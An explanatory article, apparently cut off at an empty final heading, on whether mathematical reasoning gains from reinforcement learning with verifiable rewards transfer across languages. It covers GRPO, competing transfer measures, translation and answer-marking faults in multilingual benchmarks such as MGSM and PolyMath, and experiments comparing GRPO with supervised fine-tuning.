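# Cross-lingual transfer of mathematical reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

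## What does it mean for a reasoning gain to carry over to another language?

Cross-lingual transfer of mathematical reasoning is the improvement a language model shows on mathematics problems in one language after training on problems in another. It became a practical concern once developers began training models by rewarding correct attempts at problems with known answers. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), a generator of practice problems in 14 languages, describes most of the available training material and public recipes as English-centric. People also ask the resulting models questions in other languages, such as Swahili and Telugu.

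The question matters because training on a check of numerical answers may not be neutral between languages. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) disputes the assumption that it is. Such training may seem neutral because the check looks for the same number, such as 78, whether the problem was in German or Telugu.

### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a network is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator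 and scraps of web-page metadata. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of the presidency, then stopped. Post-training refers to the steps that turn a base model into one that responds this way.

Pretraining also determines how much text in each language the model is trained on. A low-resource language, such as Swahili, Telugu or Yoruba, has little text in the pretraining data. It can still have many speakers, and Telugu has tens of millions.

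Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are both forms of post-training. In SFT, developers collect written solutions and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. In RLVR, the model writes its own solution to a problem and receives a reward if the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, defines it by its use of a program to do the checking, where older methods relied on people's preferences or on a second model trained to predict them.

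That program is the verifier, and it can be very simple. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, used a verifier for school-level word problems that extracted the final number from the model's text and compared it with the reference answer. A match earned a reward of 10, and anything else earned 0.

Before the final answer, the model writes out its working, which researchers call the chain of thought. The verifier does not read it, so the model can reason at any length, by any route and in any language, as long as the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a base model without SFT, rewarding only correct answers and a required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew longer throughout training.

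A gain of this kind may or may not carry over to other languages, and there are reasons to expect either. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, against 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Lambert describes a view that such a small amount of training mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, but expects this view to fit less well as developers use more computing for reinforcement learning. If the view is right, practice in English might bring out an ability that the model can also use on a German problem, but the gain will not carry over if practice mainly builds habits tied to English wording. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat transfer as a way to find out which of these the training produces,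 and they allow for a mixture.

### How GRPO works

Most RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025). GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), slightly before the name RLVR, and was used there with a learned reward model rather than a verifier to score the attempts. *Tulu 3* used a verifier with an earlier algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to score. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares attempts with one another. *DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with a verifier.

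A training step begins with a problem. The model writes several complete attempts at it, called rollouts, with some randomness so that they differ. The size of the group varies: 64 rollouts in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and 8 in the multilingual experiments that Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran at Apple for *GRPO Beyond English*. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward r_i, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From these rewards the algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout:

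A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

GRPO learns from problems that the model solves some of the time. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to that step.

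All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so training lowers the probability of a sound line of algebra along with the error that made the attempt fail. It also raises the probability of a muddled line in a successful attempt. These effects should roughly average out over many samples. Dobler and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps with 64 problems per step, using 256,000 rollouts per model.

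Two mechanisms usually keep the process stable. One, called clipping, removes the incentive to move a probability beyond a set range in a single update. The other is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which some teams, including Dobler and colleagues, leave out.

### Three languages in one experiment

"Training in German" can mean several things, because an experiment of this kind involves three languages. The training language is the language of the practice problems. The question language is the language of the test problems. The reasoning language is the language the model writes its chain of thought in.

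*Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training, question and reasoning languages are not all the same. A model trained on German problems received a German question about a maths club's cake sale: 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at two dollars each, 35 brownies at a dollar each, and 15 dollars of baking costs. It reasoned mostly in English, keeping the German word for biscuits, and correctly calculated a profit of 78 dollars. If the same model reasoned in English about a Swahili question, all three languages would differ. The verifier would give the same reward for an answer of 78 in either case.

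From here on, transfer means improvement on questions in a language that the training problems did not use, which Dobler and colleagues call an unseen language. This definition does not specify which language the model reasons in, so a higher Swahili score could mean that the model has become better at reasoning in Swahili, or that it has become better at reading a Swahili question and solving it in English. The difference matters to a student who wants to follow the working in Swahili, though it may not matter to a user who only wants the final answer.

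### Three measures of the gain

The simplest measure is the gain in percentage points, which is accuracy after training minus accuracy before. Dobler and colleagues report transfer this way. A known weakness of this measure is that higher starting accuracy leaves less room for improvement, so a model that starts at 90% in a language can gain at most ten points.

Yang and colleagues use a ratio, the Multilingual Transferability Index (MTI). Its first ingredient is the relative gain in a language:

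relative gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

The index divides the relative gain in an unseen language by the average relative gain in the training languages, and averages the result over the tests. A value of 1 means that the unseen language improved in the same proportion as the training languages, and higher values mean stronger transfer.

Huang and colleagues prefer the normalised gain, which measures progress against the room that was left:

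normalised gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

Accuracy here is a fraction between 0 and 1, so the formula gives the share of the model's remaining errors that training removed.

These three definitions can give very different results. Huang and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, with GRPO on English problems and tested it on MGSM, a set of school-level word problems that human translators put into ten languages. The table gives the accuracies they reported for four question languages. The last four columns are calculated from these accuracies, and "Ratio to English" is the MTI for this single test.

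| Question language | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain in points | Relative gain | Ratio to English | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 85.8 | 22.4 | 35% | 1.00 | 61% |
| Spanish | 57.7 | 77.3 | 19.6 | 34% | 0.96 | 46% |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 30% | 0.85 | 2% |
| Bengali | 1.2 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 3,858% | 109 | 47% |

Swahili's relative gain is 85% of the English one, a ratio nearly as high as Spanish's. But the model gained only 2.2 points in Swahili, compared with 22.4 in English, and training eliminated about 2% of its Swahili errors, compared with 61% of its English ones. After training, it still failed nine in ten Swahili problems. MGSM has 250 problems per language, so the Swahili gain amounts to five or six more correct answers. One fewer correct answer would have lowered the ratio from 0.85 to 0.70.

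Bengali's ratio of 109 is misleading in the opposite direction. It overstates how much Bengali benefited relative to English because the model began with about three correct answers out of 250, and almost any improvement is large relative to that. Had it begun with six, the ratio would have been 53, while the normalised gain would have moved only from 47% to 46%. The gain in points also overstates Bengali's relative benefit, since a rise of 46.3 points was impossible in English, where only 36.6 were available. On normalised gain, Bengali is about level with Spanish, which seems the most sensible reading of these rows, although the model still ends 30 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish.

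Normalised gain has problems of its own, so it should not replace the other measures. It treats every remaining error as one that training could remove, which is false when a question is mistranslated or a reference answer is wrong. It also makes small gains look large when accuracy is already close to 100%. Huang and colleagues average it over all ten languages, including English, into one score. For the model in the table, that score is just under 50%, which hides the fact that Swahili barely improved.

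The measures also disagree when starting scores are not extreme. Yang and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 English problems and tested it in eleven languages on MATH500, a harder set. English accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.2%, and the average of the other ten languages rose from 48.5% to 51.7%. The MTI was 1.16, so by that measure the unseen languages improved more than English did. The same team also calculated the ratio from gains in points, which gave 0.73, and from normalised gains, which gave 0.40. This one training run can therefore be described as showing more than complete transfer or less than half. All three figures are correct, and they differ because English had fewer errors left to remove, so its 4.4 points were a small addition to a high score but a fairly large cut in its errors.

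A ratio can also exaggerate changes when the training languages hardly improve, because their gain is the divisor. One of Yang and colleagues' variants, trained on English and Russian without a reward for correct layout, had an MTI of −3.45. The unseen languages lost about 8% of their starting accuracy on average, but the MTI fell so far below zero because the two training languages gained only about 2.5% of theirs.

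All of these measures also depend on the base model's starting score. A base model may fail a question because it cannot do the mathematics, or because it rambles and never states an answer in the form the verifier expects. Yang and colleagues ran the base model Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 with three different prompt templates and no training in between. Its Japanese accuracy ranged from 15.2% to 27.8%, and its Telugu accuracy from 1.2% to 4.4%. Changing the template alone can therefore more than triple the denominator of a relative gain. Some of the 46-point gain in Bengali may likewise come from the model learning to give an answer at all. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, SFT on English solutions raised English accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.7%, but raised Bengali accuracy from 1.2% to 26.2%. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

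No single measure is enough. Yang and colleagues agree about their own index, warning that it is unstable when starting accuracy is low and reporting it only alongside plain accuracy figures. The first figures to ask for are the accuracies in each language before and after training, since a reader can calculate all three measures from them.

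## How large is the gap between languages once the tests are corrected?

Accuracy figures for different languages come from translated tests, so a mistranslated question or a marking error can look like a model's weakness in a language. This happened with MGSM, the set of school problems that Huang and colleagues used for their Swahili and Bengali figures. After researchers at Google corrected its questions and marking, the strongest models of 2025 scored almost the same in English and all ten other languages. Some smaller models still did clearly worse in Swahili or Telugu, and even strong models did worse in languages that MGSM leaves out, such as Yoruba and Twi.

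### MGSM and its early scores

Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, built MGSM from GSM8K, a collection of English word problems. They paid professional translators to translate 250 of the problems, each needing two to eight steps, into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The translators were native speakers and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. A second translator checked a random sample. In six of the ten languages, including French and Swahili, one person translated all 250 problems. The reference answers use the digits 0 to 9 in every language, so all the languages share one answer key.

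The first scores showed very large gaps. OpenAI's GPT-3, reasoning in the language of the question, solved 53.6% of the problems in English, 11.2% in Swahili and 0.4% in Telugu, which is one problem out of 250. It solved 42.8% of the Telugu problems after Google Translate had translated them into English, so its low score in Telugu was mostly due to the language, not the arithmetic. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 62.4% in English, 45.6% in Telugu and 35.2% in Swahili, although Telugu made up only 0.02% of its training text and Swahili 0.005%.

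### Faults in the questions

By 2025 several models averaged above 90% on MGSM, a level at which a few bad questions can account for much of a model's error. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. French has far more training text than Swahili, so a shortage of data could not explain the low French score. French was also the worst language for four other models, two from Google and two from Anthropic.

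The team looked at questions that models solved in one language and missed in another, and found that some translations had changed the problem. In one English question, a glass costs 5 dollars, but every second glass costs 60% of that. In the German version, every glass after the first costs 60%. Four glasses would cost 16 dollars in English and 14 in German, so a model that understood the German perfectly would be marked wrong. Another German question asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English version asked how many were not. Some errors did little harm. One German question said Thursday instead of Tuesday, and most models worked out what it meant.

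Checking 2,500 translations by hand would have been slow, so Peter and colleagues used models to find translations that were likely to be wrong. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again and checked that the new version kept all the relevant facts. If models still could not solve the question, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original.

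They reworded 22 of the 250 English questions. One was wrong. It gives Adrien a salary of 40,000 dollars, 30% higher than Lylah's, which makes hers about 30,769 dollars, but the reference answer is correct only if hers is 28,000. Others had more than one reasonable answer. One asks how long Billy will take to prepare 60 potatoes at 95 seconds each, without specifying whether the answer should be 95 minutes or 5,700 seconds. Another asks how many fish two people caught, but it is unclear whether the starfish in their catch count as fish.

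This way of repairing a test probably inflates strong models' scores, because it revises questions they fail until models can solve them. A faithful translation that was hard because of its language could therefore also have been replaced by an easier one. The German examples are plain errors, though, which anyone checking the test by hand would have wanted to fix. Weaker models had less influence on which questions changed, so their corrected scores are better evidence on whether a gap remains.

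Automatic checks also miss errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had professional linguists mark errors in 225 machine-translated test items in nine European languages. Of the five automatic checkers, GPT-5.2 agreed with the linguists most, but it matched only 44% of the passages they had marked.

The same study estimated the effect of translation errors on five machine-translated English tests, including GSM8K. Errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 points in accuracy, after controlling for whether a model could solve the English original and for faults in the English itself. Removing the estimated effect of these errors barely changed the ranking of models. A test can therefore be good enough to choose between two models and still misrepresent the gap between two languages.

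### Faults in the marking

Peter and colleagues first extracted the models' answers with a program from a widely used MGSM page on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions and benchmarks. It works like this:

1. It looks for the word for "answer" in the question language, such as "Réponse" in French, and keeps only what follows. If the word is missing, it returns nothing.
2. It deletes every comma.
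3. It takes the last number that remains, treating a full stop as a decimal point.
4. If the number contains a point, it deletes any zeros at the end, and then the point if nothing follows it.

This works for English, where "2,000" becomes 2000. But a German or French answer may use a full stop to separate thousands, as in "2.000". The program reads the full stop as a decimal point, deletes the three zeros and then the point, and returns 2, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer.

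The program misreads other formats too. If a model writes "2 000" with a space, the program finds two numbers and keeps the last one, 000. If it writes 18 dollars as "18,00", with a decimal comma, the program deletes the comma and gets 1800. If the program were used as a verifier in training, it would withhold the reward from all these correct answers.

Bengali has its own digits, in which 78 is written ৭৮. The answer key has only 78, so a program that compares characters marks ৭৮ wrong. Models often used native digits in Bengali, but not in the other languages with their own scripts. This mismatch is the main reason Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 45.2% in Bengali and 98.4% in English.

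Digits could also distort the results of a training experiment. If the verifier rejects Bengali digits and training on English problems makes a model use them less, its Bengali score will rise even if its mathematics hasn't improved. This could also explain part of the Bengali gain that Huang and colleagues found, depending on how their verifier treated such digits.

Peter and colleagues wrote a more tolerant program, which takes the last run of digits, spaces, points and commas in the response. It drops a final ".00" or ",00" and deletes the remaining separators, so "2,000", "2.000" and "2 000" all become 2000. A separate step converts Bengali digits. The program works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. On a test with fractional answers it would turn 2.5 into 25, and the team warns others to revise it before using it for another task.

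### The corrected scores

The team released the corrected questions as MGSM-Rev2 and measured the effect of the new questions and the new marking separately. The table gives five cases, with accuracies in per cent. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model and question language | Original test | New marking only | New questions only | Both | English, both | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
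| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Swahili | 94.4 | 94.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 99.6 | 18.4 |

GPT-5's gap between French and English fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions. Fixing the marking and fixing the translations each accounted for about half of the change. In Bengali, nearly all of Gemma's improvement came from the marking, while Gemini's Swahili score rose only because of the new questions. Readers can't apply a single correction to older MGSM results, because the size of the error depends on the language and on how each model usually writes numbers.

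For GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best and worst languages now differ by at most 2.0 points, or five questions, and English is not the best language for any of the three. On school problems in these eleven languages, the gap has closed for models of this strength. Their scores are so close to 100% that MGSM can't reveal any difference that might remain on harder material. Peter and colleagues point out that some of these models may also have seen the test during training, because it has been public since 2022.

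By contrast, GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI, still gave 47 wrong answers in Swahili and only one in English, although its Swahili score rose from 75.6% to 81.2%. The problem isn't common to all low-resource languages, since it scored 98.0% in Telugu. Huang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained even smaller models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a real gap is plausible in their experiments, though faults in the test may have exaggerated it.

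### PolyMath and harder problems

Comparing strong models requires a harder test. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) provides MCLM, a set of competition problems in 55 languages. *PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer languages but a wider range of difficulty. It has 500 problems in 18 languages: MGSM's eleven plus Arabic, Indonesian, Italian, Korean, Malay, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

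The problems fall into four levels of 125. The low level reuses questions from MGSM. The medium level has university exercises, entrance exams and easier competitions. Problems at the high level come from harder contests such as AIME, and the top level consists of 100 Olympiad problems and 25 from advanced mathematics. PolyMath's main score gives each level twice the weight of the one below:

score = (1 × low + 2 × medium + 4 × high + 8 × top) / 15

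ChatGPT-4o-latest, a 2025 OpenAI model, averaged 91.6%, 40.8%, 20.4% and 13.7% on the four levels. Its unweighted average is 41.6, but its weighted score is 24.3 because the top level, where it did worst, carries more than half of the weight. The weighting also limits the effect of any faults carried over from MGSM, since the low level counts for one fifteenth of the score.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the translations for the three upper levels. Mathematicians then listed the terms translators had to get right, and language experts corrected the drafts. At the top level, the language experts found content errors in 20.0% of the Swahili drafts, 20.0% of the Thai, 18.4% of the Telugu and 14.4% of the Bengali, but only 0.8% of the French. Without the corrections, a model equally good in Swahili and French would have looked much worse in Swahili. Any test that relies on unchecked machine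 translation may have the same bias against low-resource languages.

Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from the Alibaba group that made the test, had the highest average score across all languages in 2025, at 54.6, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52.2. Wang and colleagues published scores by language for three other reasoning models, and the gaps between languages don't closely follow the amount of training text in each. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.0 in English, 50.9 in Spanish, 45.1 in Swahili and 42.3 in Korean, its worst language. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in Thai, with 36.0, and worst in Spanish, with 30.2. Accuracy usually varied by 0.5 to 1.5 points between repeated runs, so with 18 languages some of that 5.8-point spread is probably chance.

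QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, had the widest spread, at 15.7 points. This seems to be partly due to the language it reasons in. Wang and colleagues reran the test twice, first with an instruction to respond in the language of the question and then with one to respond in English. The table shows QwQ-32B's weighted scores under each instruction, and how often its chain of thought was in the question language without any instruction.

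| Question language | Reasoned in that language (%) | No instruction | Told to use question language | Told to use English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Spanish | 0.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Arabic | 87.2 | 41.6 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Japanese | 91.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 47.6 |
| Korean | 87.6 | 40.1 | 38.8 | 49.4 |
| Telugu | 8.8 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 43.5 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 40.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |

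When not told which language to reason in, QwQ-32B reasoned about Arabic, Japanese and Korean questions mostly in those languages, and scored at least ten points lower on them than in English. Instructing it to reason in English raised all three scores by 8 to 9 points, which removed most of the gap. The model must therefore have understood many of the questions it had been getting wrong well enough to solve them. Spanish had almost no gap even without the instruction, and QwQ-32B never reasoned in Spanish unless told to.

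Swahili fits this pattern less well. QwQ-32B already reasoned in English on 74% of the Swahili questions, and instructing it to always do so lowered its score by 2.7 points. Instructing it to reason in Swahili lowered its score by 12 points, even though it did so in only 55% of its chains of thought. Reasoning in English clearly worked better for this model than reasoning in Swahili, but even when instructed to use English, it scored 13.7 points lower on Swahili questions than on English ones. That gap must have some other cause, such as misreading the questions.

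The instructions changed the other two models' scores less. Averaged over all languages, DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.6 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.4 when told to use English, and they lost 0.7 and 1.0 points when told to use the question language. In some languages, DeepSeek-R1 largely did not follow the second instruction. Even with that instruction, only 10% of its chains of thought for Swahili questions were in Swahili, so its small loss is weak evidence of how well it can reason in Swahili.

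### Languages that MGSM leaves out

Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa in MGSM or PolyMath. AfriMGSM extends MGSM to other African languages. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) used both sets to test models in Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi as well as Swahili. It turned 248 MGSM questions into templates and made five versions of each with new numbers. A model that had memorised the published answers would fail on these versions. Native speakers reviewed the translations, and models were prompted to reason in English.

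The table gives the average accuracy over the five versions for three leading models of 2025.

| Question language | Gemini 3.0 Pro (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4 | 92.8 | 91.5 |
| French | 88.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Swahili | 93.0 | 87.7 | 85.1 |
| Amharic | 83.2 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| Igbo | 82.1 | 70.2 | 68.1 |
| Yoruba | 83.1 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| Twi | 70.6 | 38.5 | 43.2 |

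All three models score 5 to 7 points lower in French than in English on these questions, which do not include Google's corrections. Leading models show almost no French gap on the corrected test, so faults in the test could explain a gap of about 5 to 7 points in any language in the table. Gemini 3.0 Pro's gaps of 11 to 12 points in Amharic, Igbo and Yoruba are about twice as large, so they are probably real in part. In Twi, its gap of 24 points and GPT-5's gap of 54 are much too large for a few bad translations to explain.

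Changing the numbers in the problems lowered scores in every language. With the original numbers, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 98.0% in English and 77.8% in Twi, a gap of about 20 points, which grew to about 24 after the change. The drop was not always larger in languages with less text. Gemini's score fell slightly more in Swahili than in English, but GPT-5's fell slightly less.

Xu and colleagues turned off extended thinking where a model allowed it and set it to the minimum elsewhere, which probably widened these gaps. GPT-5 scored 95.2% on the original Swahili questions in Google's test with its default settings, but 90.7% on nearly the same questions in Xu and colleagues' evaluation with minimal thinking. Its English scores differed by less than a point. The two teams also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

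*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, addresses several of these faults. It has 100 templates in each of 15 languages, mostly European but including Arabic, Hindi and Marathi. Native speakers adapted the currencies and units as well as the words. The team then reviewed by hand every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong and changed only the faulty ones. This avoids the main weakness of Google's procedure, because a sound question stays in the test even if the model cannot solve it.

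Gaps remained in the open-weight models the team tested. The team fitted a statistical model to the results, measuring each language's resources by its number of web pages. An increase of one standard deviation in that measure multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 68%. By the same estimate, a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was smaller in larger models, which fits the pattern in Google's corrected scores.

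Some of this gap comes from the answer format. Models were prompted to put the final number in a box, and any response without a readable answer counted as wrong. Models followed the format in 94.5% of cases in German but only 77.1% in Marathi. Format cannot explain the whole gap, because Enevoldsen and colleagues found that language resources also affected whether the right intermediate results appeared in the working. That effect was a little over half as strong as the effect on final answers (0.45 against 0.77 in log-odds).

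These tests don't settle how large the gap between languages is for the leading models of late 2026. The scores for Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi come from 2025 models with little or no thinking, on school problems that still contain known errors. PolyMath does not include those four languages, so it doesn't measure the gap on competition problems for the languages where the gap on school problems is widest.

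## Does reinforcement learning in one language improve mathematics in others?

Reinforcement learning in one language usually improves mathematics in others. In controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026, small open models trained with GRPO on problems in one language also got better at problems in most of the other languages tested, including some with a different script. Scores in Swahili often rose little. It is harder to tell how much of the gain is better mathematics, because many of the experiments began with base models, which often fail to state an answer in the format the verifier requires, and training also corrects that.

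### GRPO and SFT on the same problems

Huang and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on the same problems. They took about 8,000 school problems with worked solutions from GSM8K, had one language model translate them into six other languages, and had another check the translations. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base, each on one language, using the worked solutions for SFT and only the final answers for GRPO. They ran both methods for three epochs.

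The table shows accuracy on MGSM in per cent, averaged over six runs of the test.

| Question language | Untrained | SFT on English | GRPO on English | GRPO on German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.4 | 64.7 | 85.8 | 91.0 |
| Spanish | 57.7 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| Chinese | 48.3 | 54.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| French | 38.9 | 56.2 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| German | 33.5 | 50.7 | 70.8 | 80.5 |
| Russian | 30.3 | 55.5 | 64.9 | 81.3 |
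| Japanese | 19.5 | 36.9 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Thai | 17.6 | 44.1 | 61.0 | 75.3 |
| Swahili | 7.3 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| Bengali | 1.2 | 26.2 | 47.5 | 63.3 |
| Average | 31.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 71.5 |

Training on English problems raised the average from 31.8% to 62.7% with GRPO, but only to 45.2% with SFT. GRPO did better than SFT in all ten languages. The paper's text gives GRPO's smallest lead as 9.4 points, in Russian, but the table shows a lead of only 2.6 points in Swahili, where neither method helped much.

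Two other base models followed the same pattern with English training. SmolLM3-3B-Base rose from 19.0% to 38.6% with SFT and 64.6% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 52.2% to 56.4% with SFT and 75.0% with GRPO. Swahili scores improved more in these models, reaching 16.5% and 19.2% with GRPO, but remained the lowest of the ten languages in both. When the team trained SmolLM3 on German instead, GRPO beat SFT by 11.7 points in Swahili, which the paper's text mislabels as Swedish.

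GRPO's lead over SFT was less consistent across languages on harder problems. For MMath500, a version of the MATH500 test in six languages, the team trained the 3B model on a larger set of 45,000 problems. With English training, GRPO averaged 55.7% and SFT 46.8%. Nearly all of the gap came from Japanese, where GRPO scored 54.2% and SFT 18.1%, and Chinese, where they scored 53.7% and 33.6%. SFT did about as well as GRPO in French and Spanish, and better in German (56.0% against 50.9%).

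SFT may also have done badly on MGSM because the solutions were poor training data for these models. Training the 7B model on the English solutions lowered its English accuracy from 75.9% to 71.8%, which left little improvement to transfer to other languages.

The team's rejection-sampling experiment supports this reading. In rejection sampling, researchers collect many solutions from a model, discard those with wrong answers, and fine-tune a model on the rest. The team sampled ten solutions per problem from the GRPO-trained model and kept the amount of training data the same as for SFT. With German training problems, the average MGSM score was 46.3% after SFT on the original solutions, 66.8% after SFT on the sampled solutions, and 71.5% after GRPO.

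Huang and colleagues take this ranking as evidence that exploring solutions during training helps a model generalise. But imitation alone closed about four fifths of the gap between SFT and GRPO once the model had better solutions to imitate, although GRPO was needed to produce them. The gap therefore depends more on the solutions the model learns from than on whether it learns by imitation or by reward. GRPO's remaining lead of 4.7 points could come from learning from failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards.

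Running SFT before reinforcement learning, as developers often do, worked badly here. GRPO on German problems averaged 71.5% on its own, 63.4% after 100 steps of SFT, and 52.6% after full SFT. One English run with 100 steps of SFT ended at 32.7%, barely above the untrained model, with 58.9% in Chinese and 20.5% in French. Something probably went wrong in that run. The six repetitions behind each average repeated only the test, so they do not show how much the results would change if the team trained the same model again.

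### Why German training did better than English

Training in English gave the lowest average of the seven training languages. Training in Chinese gave an average of 66.0%, and training in Spanish, Russian, French or Japanese gave between 69.4% and 70.9%. The German-trained model also outperformed the English-trained one on English questions.

Six training languages beat English, so a lucky German run cannot explain the pattern, but an unlucky English run might explain some of it. The English-trained model scored 64.9% in Russian, at least 13 points below the models trained in other languages. German's lead was also smaller in the other models, at 5.3 points in SmolLM3 and 2.0 in Qwen2.5-7B-Base, compared with 8.8 in the 3B model. Dobler and colleagues later trained nine models and found more mixed results.

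Huang and colleagues' best-supported explanation is the language the models reason in. The models trained in German and Chinese averaged 61.4% and 61.3% on MMath500. They had shifted mostly to reasoning in English and almost never reasoned in German or Chinese, even when the question was in that language. The English-trained model averaged 55.7% and still reasoned in German on 96% of German questions.

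To test whether the drift mattered, the team added an instruction to reason in the language of the question, during both training and testing. With Chinese training, the model then reasoned in Chinese on 99.6% of Chinese questions and in German on 97.3% of German ones, and its average score fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. With German training, the model still never reasoned in German despite the instruction, so its score of 60.5% doesn't show how reasoning in German would affect performance. When the team added a language-consistency reward, the model reasoned in German on 99.9% of German questions, and its average fell to 52.0%.

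That reward makes the German result harder to interpret because it had as much weight as the reward for a correct answer. A wrong solution in German could receive at least as much reward as a correct one in English, which weakened the incentive to improve at mathematics. The Chinese result does not have this problem, since the instruction alone produced the drop. In both cases, the models lost their whole lead over the English-trained model once they kept to the language of the question.

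English reasoning is therefore a good explanation for the advantage of German and Chinese training, but it can't explain all of the transfer. The English-trained model's accuracy on German questions rose from 16.3% to 50.9% while it continued to reason in German. Even the German-trained model with the consistency reward averaged 21 points higher than the untrained model.

The team also suggests that German problems lead to more varied attempts. They sampled six responses per question from the untrained model and measured how much the wording overlapped. The overlap score was 0.621 in English and 0.425 in German, the lowest of six languages. Varied attempts should help GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail. Ranking the six languages by variety also gives nearly the same order as ranking them by MGSM average after training, with only Chinese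 and Spanish swapped. But the untrained model was also less accurate in the languages where its attempts varied more, and the team ran no experiment that changed only variety.

The weakest explanation is based on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes from a text to predict the next token. Huang and colleagues recorded the last layer's states on MMath500 questions before and after training. The centre of these states moved by 1.75 units with German training, 1.82 with Chinese and 2.26 with English. The team proposes that smaller changes preserve the reasoning structures, common to all languages, that the model acquired in pretraining.

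Accuracy does not follow this measure of movement closely enough to support that claim. The German-trained model with the consistency reward moved 1.91 units, less than the English-trained model, but scored 3.7 points lower. A second measure of movement ranged only from 41.2 to 41.7 across the five models. Even if accuracy had followed movement exactly, something else, such as the choice of reasoning language, could have caused both.

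### Open models and a matched comparison

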